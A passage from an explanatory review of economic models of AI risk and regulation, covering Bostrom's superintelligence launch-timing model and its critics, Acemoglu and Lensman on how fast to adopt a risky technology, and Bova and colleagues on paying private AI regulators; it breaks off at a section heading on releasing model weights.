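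Many welfare functions give extra weight to gains for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this weight would make the best launch date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor tend to benefit from an early launch. He gives no table for this, and the direction depends on who counts as worse off. The date moves earlier if the worse off are those with the fewest years left, but later if they are those who have lived the fewest years so far, because gains for the young then count more. It would move much later if life beyond about 70 added little value, since the old would then have little to gain and the young a great deal to lose.

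Bostrom rejects that last view, arguing that people may tire of life at 80 only because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it covers only months, so it provides little evidence about how they would value centuries.

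### Other routes to a long life

As in Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls if medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. In the now-or-never case, a 10% chance that people alive today will get their 1,400 years anyway raises life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 years to 176 and lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 87%. A 50% chance lowers it to 49%.

Bostrom tests what happens if the death rate drops to 0.07% before launch. In his first scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to 14.9 if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%. One commenter objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a drop in the death rate is. The commenter also objected that he leaves out cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later.

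Bostrom replied that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer, but that longevity research has been slow so far and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also sees a further reason to pause late rather than early, since AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine. The reply is reasonable, but the main tables are still based on the assumption that no such breakthrough comes before launch.

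Another commenter objected that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few people used the AI to rule everyone else forever. The model gives failure a value of zero, so any chance of such an outcome would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom mentions that the model also errs in the other direction, because a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive.

### Leaving out future people

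Most of the criticism concerns whose welfare counts. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected in the comments that under the person-affecting view, every past generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. He argued that people and governments clearly care whether humanity continues.

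Bostrom answered that the view is worth examining separately as one part of a more plausible mixture, though he doesn't regard it as correct on its own. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but a government can put its present citizens first and still give some weight to later generations, and even a small weight makes a large difference here.

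A commenter tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch, calculated from the formula, drops from about 19% to 6%. A small loss of life expectancy allows such a large reduction in risk because life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it.

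A planner who cared only about humanity's long-run survival would wait longer still. The danger in waiting would then be that something else wipes out humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula says to wait about 38 years, until the risk is about 1%. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compared the same two dangers and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

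In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström raises objections that would hold even if only living people counted. He argues that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences, including the wish that humanity should go on. He guesses that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of death in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but one would be a useful test of the model. At a discount rate of 3% and equal quality of life, someone who would accept at most 1% in the now-or-never choice has a γ of about 0.98, far above Bostrom's range.

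The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the comments, noting that people also want their children to have happy lives. Bostrom replied that people care about their parents too, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

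Häggström also argues that no one should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue the paper doesn't discuss. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse the operation, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who refused. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom said the analysis could inform whoever makes the decision, without settling who that should be.

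Finally, Häggström worries that readers will treat the paper as a case for speed, while Bostrom can always answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom states in the paper that it supports no particular policy, and he lists ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as pushing development into secret or military projects. But when Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

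## How fast to adopt a risky technology: Acemoglu and Lensman (2024)

Bostrom's planner launches a superintelligence once, for everyone. But most AI spreads gradually, and a government could allow it in some industries years before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly a new technology should spread if it might be harmful and society can learn about the danger by waiting.

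### When a sector should switch

In the model, each sector uses either an old technology, with output Q_O, or a new one, whose output Q_N grows faster. There is some probability of a disaster, meaning that the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses. After a disaster, some of the sectors that adopted the new technology can never switch back. For example, a school system may be unable to get rid of chatbots, and nobody can take back published model weights.

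These are the inputs. (Acemoglu and Lensman write μ for p and δ for d.)

| Input | Value in the figures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the old technology, g_O | 2% a year | Trend growth in rich countries |
| Growth of the new technology, g_N | 2.6% or 3.8% a year | McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation add 0.6 to 3.6 points |
| Discount rate, ρ | 4% a year | Chosen to give a risk-free interest rate of 4% |
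| Probability that a disaster is coming, p | 20% at the start | Twice the median extinction risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms |
| Hazard rate if a disaster is coming, λ | 5% a year | Assumed average wait of 20 years |
| Yearly damage after a disaster, d | 1 to 5 times the sector's output | Assumption |
| Chance that a sector cannot switch back, η | 50% | Assumption |

Every year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. After t quiet years, the probability is

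p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀e^(−λt))

so it falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, pλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the loss in that case, which is the future output of the old technology plus the future damage in excess of what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − g turns a growing yearly amount into a present value. The condition assumes d is at least 1, so any sector that can switch back after a disaster should do so.

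The planner is risk-neutral (γ = 0). The reason to wait is that a sector can adopt later if the technology proves safe, but may be unable to undo adoption if it proves harmful.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

The two technologies start out equally productive, so without the risk of disaster, every sector should switch as soon as the new one becomes more productive. With the risk, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

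A sector with d = 3 that gets stuck suffers damage of three times its output but still produces that output, so its net loss is 2Q_N a year. This loss grows with the technology, and its present value is 143 times Q_N if growth is 2.6% and 1,000 times Q_N if growth is 3.8%. The gain from adopting a year earlier can never exceed one year's output, however fast the technology grows. Faster growth therefore raises the possible loss from a disaster far more than it raises what is lost by a short delay, so the planner needs to be surer that no disaster is coming. The sector should adopt once p has fallen to about 4% if growth is 2.6%, but only once it has fallen to about 2% if growth is 3.8%.

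But faster growth also favors earlier adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. This effect dominates in sectors where damage would barely exceed output. Solving the adoption condition shows that the safest sector should switch after 9 years at 3.8% growth and after 18 years at 2.6%. Total adoption should be higher for the faster-growing technology for about the first 22 years and lower after that.

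### When the damage is a fixed amount

In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman replace proportional damage with a fixed yearly amount in each sector, from one to five times initial output. At the start, the benefits and harms are the same as before. But faster growth now always speeds up adoption. These are the dates that solve the two versions of the condition, in years from the start:

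| Damage and growth of the new technology | Safest sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 2.6% | 18 | 35 | 43 |
| Proportional, 3.8% | 9 | 48 | 59 |
| Fixed, 2.6% | 8 | 16 | 21 |
| Fixed, 3.8% | 2 | 7 | 10 |

At 3.8% growth, changing the damage from proportional to fixed moves full adoption from year 59 to year 10. A modeller who reported only the initial benefit-harm ratio would miss this difference, because the ratio starts out the same in both versions. It never improves if damage is proportional, but if damage is fixed, the technology's output exceeds even the largest damage after 42 years, so getting stuck with it is a temporary problem.

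Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many of AI's conjectured dangers fit the proportional version better, since a system that writes better also produces better disinformation. That seems right for deliberate misuse, but other harms have a ceiling. For example, if chatbots stop students from learning, the damage cannot exceed the value of what the students would have learned, however capable the chatbots become.

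The proportional version also implies very large losses. If every sector has adopted and a disaster strikes, half of them are stuck with average damage of three times their output. Total damage then exceeds the economy's output, and the shortfall grows every year. Damage could exceed output if it includes deaths, since Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption. But a loss that already exceeds output and grows without limit is a strong assumption on which to base a delay of decades.

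The published abstract states the main result more carefully than the abstract of the 2023 working paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. The working paper's abstract gives proportional damage as the only condition for slower adoption, and the published one adds that the damage must be large.

### The gap between discounting and growth

The discount rate affects the result mainly through ρ − g_N, its gap from the growth rate of the new technology. At a discount rate of 4%, the gap is 1.4 points if the technology grows at 2.6% and only 0.2 points if it grows at 3.8%. Small changes in ρ therefore have large effects on the faster case:

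| Discount rate | Full adoption at 2.6% growth | Full adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 44 years | 71 years |
| 4% | 43 years | 59 years |
| 4.5% | 39 years | 39 years |
| 5% | 36 years | 32 years |
| 7% | 28 years | 20 years |

Above a break-even discount rate of about 4.5%, faster growth brings full adoption forward, even though damage is still large and proportional. The break-even rate is within half a percentage point of the rate Acemoglu and Lensman chose, so the paper's most surprising comparison depends on that choice.

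As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption at any given date falls toward zero. At 3.99% growth and a 4% discount rate, full adoption takes 113 years. Adoption is slow because the present value of the technology's future output is extremely large. Delay loses only a small share of that value, while getting stuck with the technology after a disaster causes an extremely large loss.

If growth reaches the discount rate, total welfare becomes infinite and the model gives no answer. This rules out much of the McKinsey forecast that supplied the growth rates. The middle of its range would put g_N at 4.1%, already above the discount rate, and the top at 5.6%. Of the official discount rates described earlier, the American 2% and 3% and the British 3.5% are all too low for the case with 3.8% growth.

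The gap is also narrow because γ is assumed to be zero. In Ramsey's formula, faster growth raises the discount rate on consumption by γ·g, so at γ = 1 the gap would stay the same however fast consumption grew. Acemoglu and Lensman leave risk aversion to future work. Adding it would require more than changing γ, because the usual utility formulas don't work when damage pushes consumption below zero. Risk aversion could also increase caution, since a disaster would make people poorer just when they value consumption most.

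### Other robustness checks

The appendix also draws d from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 5, so that damage is below output in a fifth of sectors. Faster growth speeds up adoption in these safer sectors. Waiting can still be worthwhile for them, because a sector that gets stuck early loses output until the new technology has improved enough to outweigh its damage. The other sectors adopt on the same dates as before.

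In another check, sectors differ in how productive the new technology is for them rather than in how much damage it does. Faster growth still slows adoption eventually, but the adoption curve can change shape. In the main model, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, while here learning pushes the curve towards flattening out over time. Adoption is still gradual when productivity, damage and the chance of getting stuck all vary at once.

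These checks change the model's structure but keep the same values for ρ, p, λ and η. Halving the initial probability of disaster instead, to the survey's own figure of 10%, shortens the wait for full adoption to 32 years at 2.6% growth and 46 years at 3.8%, so the faster-growing technology still takes longer. Doubling λ, so that a disaster would arrive after ten years on average, shortens the wait to 32 and 39 years, because each year without a disaster is then stronger evidence that the technology is safe.

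### Taxes and bans

Firms adopt too early if they bear only a share s of the damage (γ in the paper). In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, if total damage is d times output, a firm bears the square root of d times its output, so it bears twice its output when total damage is four times output. Without regulation, full adoption then takes 31 years instead of 43 at 2.6% growth, and 40 instead of 59 at 3.8%. The welfare loss compared with the best path is worth about four months of today's output at 2.6% growth and about three and a half years' at 3.8%.

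A tax on using the new technology can correct this. For each sector, the right yearly tax is the expected damage that the firm ignores:

tax = pλη × (d − s)/(ρ − g_N) × Q_N

At the start, the tax on the most dangerous sector equals 99% of its output at 2.6% growth and nearly seven times its output at 3.8%, so it amounts to a ban. The tax falls as confidence in the technology grows. By the date when that sector should adopt the technology, the tax is 14% of output at the lower growth rate and 45% at the higher one.

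Setting a separate tax for each sector requires detailed knowledge of the damage in each. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. It therefore reaches the best outcome only if firms in more harmful sectors also bear more of the damage themselves. That condition can easily fail. For example, disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company.

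The alternative, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, is to ban the new technology in the more harmful sectors until a set date and leave the other sectors free to adopt it. They prove that some ban of this kind always improves on no regulation, but they do not calculate the gains. The table shows the gains, calculated with their values at 2.6% growth, on a scale from 0% (no improvement on free adoption) to 100% (the best possible path).

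| Damage that firms bear | Single tax for all sectors | Ban in the most harmful three quarters of sectors for 37.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| More in more harmful sectors (s = √d) | 100% | 83% |
| The same in every sector (s = 1) | 91% | 95% |

In the bottom row, the tax can only make every sector switch at once, in year 35. The ban does slightly better because it lets the safest quarter of sectors adopt early, but both policies recover most of the loss. A regulator who could rank sectors by harm but not measure the harm would probably find the ban easier to design. Combining the ban with a tax would do better than either alone.

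### Learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology spreads widely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use AI.

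Gans's model has two periods. Each unit of AI use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner chooses the share x of possible uses to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period is also x. Suppose b = 1, d = 3 and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI if the probability of harm is below b/d, or 33%.

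If adoption is reversible, learning by doing raises that limit to 49%. Full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the planner can stop if it is. Between 33% and 49%, the planner accepts an expected loss at first to get this information.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner should adopt fully only when the probability of harm is below 21%. Between 21% and about 37%, partial adoption is best, and at 33% the best share is one half. Learning therefore makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one bolder. (Some of the closed formulas in the 2024 draft do not match its welfare function, so these figures come from maximizing the function directly.)

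Gans's general results compare first-period adoption with a world in which nobody learns anything:

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if the planner is optimistic, faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if the planner is optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about whether learning requires use, and irreversibility determines how much that matters. Neither paper measures how people learn about AI's harms, which probably varies from one harm to another. Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps with cyberattacks but, as Gans points out, they are much less able to show how a new social media algorithm will change people's behaviour over several years.

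### Testing before release

A developer can also learn from a limited release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer who can try an AI system on m people before deciding whether to offer it to all N. The chance that the test produces useful information is

(m/κ)^a

up to a maximum of 1, where κ is the number of testers needed to be sure of learning something. The exponent a determines how much a small test reveals. If a is close to zero, a handful of users is almost enough, and the planner can learn with hardly any exposure, much as in lab learning. If a is 1 and κ is the whole population, the chance of learning is proportional to use, as it is for a harmful AI in Gans's model. Much of the disagreement about speed therefore comes down to how many people must use a system before its harms become visible.

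When an untested release would do more harm than good on average, the best test size is

m = κ × (a·Λ·N/κ)^(1/(1−a))

or κ, if that is smaller. Λ is a benefit-harm ratio for information. It divides the expected later gain per person from releasing the system only if the results are good by the expected net loss today from each extra tester, after weighting the two periods. Suppose that a = 0.5, κ is a tenth of the population and Λ = 0.1. The best test then covers 2.5% of the population. Doubling Λ quadruples the test to 10%, so an error in the ratio leads to a much larger error in the policy.

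Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can withdraw a system completely after the test. That makes a trial far safer than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where half the sectors that try the new technology cannot return to the old one after a disaster.

Guerreiro and colleagues also reach a different conclusion about taxes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms and the government agree on how likely a disaster is, so a tax only has to make firms pay for the damage they ignore. Guerreiro and colleagues let developers be more optimistic than the regulator. An optimistic developer takes too much risk even if it must pay for all the harm, because it expects to owe little. The regulator could set a higher tax for optimists, but they would pretend to be pessimists to avoid it. A two-stage approval process avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what developers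 believe. The regulator first limits the number of testers, then approves or withdraws the system based on the results.

In the 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro and colleagues recall that many people at first doubted that firms would deliberately restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite a real example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. This example shows that a developer may choose to test, but not that it will choose the best test size for society. In their model, developers test on too many people because they ignore most of the harm to others.

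Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow learning from both use and the passage of time, and assume nobody can scale the technology back down. The regulator caps how far a firm may scale up by each date and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how much more the firm will learn or how much less the firm cares about harm. It is also the only such policy the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. To calculate the cap, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful, a discount rate and an estimate of how harm grows with scale.

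## Private regulators of AI companies: Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023)

The models of adoption assume a regulator that carries out its policy competently. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask in *Both Eyes Open* how a government could get regulators to do the job well. They study a 2019 proposal by Clark and Hadfield for "regulatory markets", in which AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator and the regulators compete for their business. Inspecting advanced AI properly is expensive, and a government may not be able to tell careful regulators from careless ones. The simulation compares two ways of paying the regulators.

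### Firms and regulators that copy success

The simulation has 50 firms and 50 regulators. A high-quality regulator catches 60% of unsafe firms, and a low-quality one catches none. Firms see which kind they face and then follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality regulator. Occasionally, a player compares its payoff with a peer's and tends to adopt the strategy with the higher payoff. Very rarely, a player tries a new strategy. The output is the long-run share of time that the two populations spend in each combination of strategies.

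The firms' side comes from a model of an AI race by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Two firms compete for a prize B. A safe firm needs time W to finish and an unsafe firm needs only W/s, where s is the speed advantage of skipping precautions. With probability p, an unsafe firm suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. (Bova and colleagues write p_r for this risk and p for the chance of avoiding it.)

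| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prize divided by development time, B/W | 100 | Convention, same as in the 2019 model |
| Short-term value of the market, b | 4 | Convention, same as in the 2019 model |
| Cost of safety to a firm, c | 1 | Convention, same as in the 2019 model |
| Speed advantage, s | 1 to 5 | Varied |
| Risk of disaster for an unsafe firm, p | 0 to 100% | Varied |
| Detection rate, high-quality regulator | 60% | Chosen because it works best in the model |
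| Detection rate, low-quality regulator | 0 | Simplification |
| Speed of a firm after a regulator catches it | Half that of a safe firm | Judgement about realistic penalties |
| Regulator's profit before any incentive | −1 if high quality, 0 if low | Assumption |
| Government incentive per firm regulated | 1.2 | Set slightly above the profit gap of 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.02 | Set so that players copy a clearly more successful peer 90% of the time |

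None of these values comes from data on AI companies or their auditors. Bova and colleagues fix several of them because earlier work on similar models found that they had little influence.

### When society prefers safety and when firms choose it

At B/W = 100, the short-term market and the cost of safety are small enough to ignore. Without regulation, a firm's payoffs are then:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
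|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm | (1 − p) × 100s | (1 − p) × 50s |

Two safe firms each have an even chance of the prize, so each expects 50. Two unsafe firms each expect (1 − p) × 50s. Welfare in the baseline is the sum of the firms' payoffs, so society prefers safety if 50 exceeds (1 − p) × 50s, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

Firms decide differently because an unsafe firm beats a safe one. Safety spreads through copying more easily than recklessness does if it pays better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 50 + 0 to exceed (1 − p) × 150s, or

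p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, society prefers safety if the risk is above 33%, but firms choose it unprompted only above 78%. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone. (The preprint's text prints both inequalities the wrong way round, and its payoff table leaves out a factor of s that would put the second threshold at 71%.)

The dilemma comes entirely from the winner-takes-all prize. If each firm kept half of the market whatever its rival did, the two thresholds would be the same. More rivals make the problem worse. In Han and colleagues' five-firm version, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, while society's stays at 33%. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises models of AI regulation for concentrating on such races, since companies can also cooperate, for example by sharing safety benchmarks.

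### Two ways to pay a regulator

Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe firm. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, it pays every regulator but takes the money back if an unsafe firm slips through. With the values above, a regulator earns:

| What firms do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
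|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under high quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

At 60% detection, a bounty of 1.2 earns a high-quality regulator 0.72 on average, less than the extra cost of 1 for being high quality. A bounty above 1.67 would cover that cost while firms were unsafe, but the income would disappear once they became safe. Regulators therefore choose low quality, and firms in the dilemma zone stay unsafe.

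Under the vigilant incentive, high-quality regulation is profitable if firms respond to it. But low quality is more profitable when firms are safe whatever the regulator does, so some regulators become careless and unsafe behaviour can then return. If firms are unsafe whatever the regulator does, high quality loses money, so most regulators stop investing in it.

### What detection does to the thresholds

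Bova and colleagues chose the 60% detection rate because it brings firms' behaviour close to what society prefers. They say that nobody knows in advance what rate real regulators would achieve. Restoring the missing factor of s and ignoring the cost of safety, the payoffs give these thresholds for firms that face a high-quality regulator:

| Detection rate | Firms choose safety at s = 1.5 if the risk exceeds | At s = 4 |
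|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 92% |
| 30% | 66% | 87% |
| 60% | 41% | 78% |
| 80% | Any risk | 57% |
| *Society's threshold* | *33%* | *75%* |

A rate of about 65% would match society's threshold at every speed advantage. At 30%, regulators don't change firms' behaviour in most of the dilemma zone, and at 80%, they make firms act safely in many cases where society would prefer firms to take the risk. The welfare results at 60% therefore describe a nearly ideal regulator.

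### Overregulation as a welfare loss

Bova and colleagues use "overregulation" for rules that slow firms down when society would prefer speed. With vigilant incentives, private regulators raise welfare in the dilemma zone and lower it slightly outside. A government regulator with the same detection rate makes every firm in the zone safe but causes a massive loss of welfare elsewhere, because it keeps catching and slowing firms that society would prefer to leave alone. Two cases worked out from the payoffs, per firm, show the difference:

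| | s = 1.5, risk of 60% | s = 4, risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 30 | 100 |
| Every firm safe | 50 | 50 |
| Government regulator, 60% detection | 50 | 70 |

In the case on the left, the government regulator deters all unsafe behaviour and raises welfare by two thirds. In the case on the right, firms stay unsafe despite the regulator, and welfare falls by 30%. In both cases, welfare under private regulators is between its levels under no regulation and under government regulation, and closer to the higher of the two. Whether private or government regulation is better therefore depends on the risk and the speed advantage, and Bova and colleagues prefer private regulators because a government is unlikely to know either.

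The comparison is somewhat unfair to governments because the simulated government regulator never adjusts its effort, while private regulators give up when they achieve nothing. The vigilant incentive also works only if the government finds out which unsafe firms its regulators missed. A government with that information could presumably adjust its own inspections. Bova and colleagues accept that private regulators would need strong government monitoring alongside them, and they do not model firms bribing or befriending their regulators.

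In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), strict rules can also lower welfare by driving the company that supplies the underlying AI model out of the market, and the effect of regulation on welfare is ambiguous.

### Harm to outsiders

In the baseline, a disaster costs only the firm that caused it, and welfare includes neither customers nor victims. Bova and colleagues then add an externality worth 20% of the benefits to society of having new AI capabilities as soon as possible. They describe it only in words. The natural reading is that an unsafe success brings society a benefit proportional to s, and a disaster costs outsiders 20% of that amount. If x is the harm as a share of the benefit, society prefers safety when

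p > (1 − 1/s) ÷ (1 + x)

With x = 0.2, the threshold falls from 33% to 28% at s = 1.5, and from 75% to 62.5% at s = 4. Firms don't bear the harm, so their behaviour doesn't change, and the dilemma zone expands to include lower levels of risk. Bova and colleagues find that private regulators then improve welfare significantly more, and that overregulation is no longer an important concern once the externality is large enough.

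A harm of 20% is very small compared with the harms in the earlier models. The benefit-harm ratio is 1/x, so here the benefit is five times the harm, whereas the harm from extinction would far exceed any benefit from AI's early arrival. If the harm were ten times the benefit, society would prefer safety once the risk exceeded 3% at s = 1.5 or 7% at s = 4.

Bova and colleagues also model a disaster that hits every company. This enlarges the dilemma zone but makes firms easier for regulators to deter. Han and colleagues had found that sharing the risk made little difference in a short race, because a safe firm that is losing to an unsafe one already stands to gain little, so a disaster would take little from it.

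### The hidden value of speed

The model gives speed a very high value, although it has no discount rate. It divides the prize by development time, so a technology that takes a quarter of the time to develop is worth four times as much. This calculation could suit a firm that goes straight from one race to the next. For a society that gets a particular technology once, the usual approach would be to discount the benefit for the extra wait.

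Suppose safe development takes ten years, and the benefit is the same whenever it arrives. Society then prefers safety if p exceeds 1 − e^(−10ρ(1 − 1/s)), where ρ is the discount rate on the benefit. This changes the thresholds, without any externality, as follows:

| Value of speed | s = 1.5 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize divided by time, as in the model | 33% | 75% |
| Discount rate of 7% | 21% | 41% |
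| Discount rate of 2% | 6% | 14% |

Getting the model's 75% at s = 4 would require a discount rate of about 18% a year. At 2%, with the firms' payoffs discounted in the same way, the dilemma zone at s = 4 would run from 14% to 71% instead of from 75% to 92%. Much of the regulation classed as excessive in the model would then be worthwhile.

### Why an even average is a strong belief

Bova and colleagues choose the detection rate and the incentive by averaging welfare over every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every risk from 0 to 100%. They treat all values in these ranges as equally likely, as Jones does in his Monte Carlo simulation. Average welfare jumps once the incentive exceeds 1, where high quality becomes worthwhile, and falls if the incentive is too generous.

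An even average is less neutral than it looks, because its centre is a risk of 50% and a speed advantage of 3. At that speed, society prefers safety only when the risk is above 67%, so regulation does harm in the typical case. Over the whole range, society prefers unsafe development in 60% of cases, and only 27% fall in the dilemma zone, where regulation could help.

Bova and colleagues use large language models as an example. For illustration, they put the risk of an AI disaster through misinformation at around 50% and the speed advantage of skipping safety (s) at around 4, on the grounds that progress would have been far slower if companies had waited until their models stopped inventing facts. They conclude that regulation would mainly bring overregulation. In their model, when s = 4, society should rush any technology with a disaster risk below 75%, which includes one with an even chance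 of disaster. At a risk of 50%, the break-even speed advantage is 2, so the conclusion reverses if skipping safety saves less than half the time. It would also reverse at s = 4 with an external harm of half the benefit.

An even average also depends on the range and on which quantity the modeller spreads evenly. The next table compares three choices, all with risk spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The last two columns give the change in average welfare compared with no regulation, excluding the externality and the cost of safety.

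| Spread evenly | Cases in the dilemma zone | Ideal regulation | Every firm safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed advantage from 1 to 5 | 27% | +5.5% | −38% |
| Speed advantage from 1 to 2 | 46% | +16% | +6% |
| Time an unsafe firm needs, from 20% to 100% of a safe firm's | 40% | +11% | −15% |

The top and bottom rows cover the same speeds, since a firm that is five times as fast needs 20% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the speed advantage has no reason to spread it evenly rather than the time saved, yet the choice doubles the gain from ideal regulation. Narrowing the range to 2 makes even a blanket safety rule better than no rule.

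The average also assumes that risk and speed are unrelated. Some people expect faster development to be riskier, which Bova and colleagues say would put much more weight on the dilemma zone, but this depends on how risk and speed are related. If risk rose in a straight line from 0 at s = 1 to 100% at s = 5, only 18% of cases would fall in the zone, fewer than in the evenly weighted average.

### The 2019 model and the published version

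Han and colleagues had already warned that a misplaced safety rule could destroy the gains from innovation. They also showed that the length of the race matters. With their prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds gives the B/W of 100 that Bova and colleagues use. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and firms care mainly about the short-term market. Speed then stops affecting society's threshold, which becomes 2c/b if nobody monitors the firms. With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 50%, and halving c, the cost of safety, would lower it to 25%.

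So two inputs that hardly matter in a short race determine the result in a long one. Firms that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move can also be too cautious in a long race, choosing safety at any risk above 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that a government may then need to encourage risk-taking. Bova and colleagues do not test a long race, so their results apply only where the prize is large and close.

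The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), has the same co-authors and the same main results. It calls the regulators auditors and the bounties "adversarial incentives", and it repeats the reversed inequalities and the missing factor of s. Its appendix adds several useful tests:

| Change | Effect under vigilant incentives |
|---|---|
| 10 auditors instead of 50 | None |
| 10 AI companies instead of 50 | Auditing reduces risk less |
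| No profit gap between good and bad auditors | High quality becomes normal everywhere |
| Profit gap larger than the incentive | High quality does not spread |
| Low-quality auditors catch some unsafe firms | The same incentive achieves less |
| A fifth of the incentive paid as a bounty | The system collapses |
| Large penalty for auditors after a disaster | Low quality disappears except at the lowest risks |

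The test with ten companies matters most for advanced AI, which only a few companies can afford to build. Companies behave more randomly when they have so few others to copy, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han warn that auditing may then no longer be enough to protect society. An incentive of 1.2 also leaves little room for error, since the payoffs imply that it stops being enough once low-quality auditors catch about 41% of unsafe companies.

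Both versions vary the strength of imitation, so that players copy a clearly more successful peer 75% or 95% of the time instead of 90%. The preprint describes the results as robust to this change, but the appendix to the published version reports that auditing works less well when players learn more noisily. The listed learning rate of 0.02 also suits only the firms, whose payoffs differ by tens of points. At that rate, an auditor with a payoff of 0 would copy one with a payoff of 0.2 only 50.1% of the time. The appendix mentions separate rates for the two populations, but the parameter table lists only one.

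Later work by the same group, *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026), adds users and the media as players alongside developers and regulators. This begins to fill another gap that *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies, the social setting in which companies develop AI.

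## Releasing model weights: Commey (2026)

Auditors can slow or stop an AI system only while its developer controls it. A developer gives up that control by publishing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. People can then copy the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks when society gains from withholding a model that could help both attackers and defenders. The main application is cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws can help people exploit them or fix them.

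### Four ways to release a model

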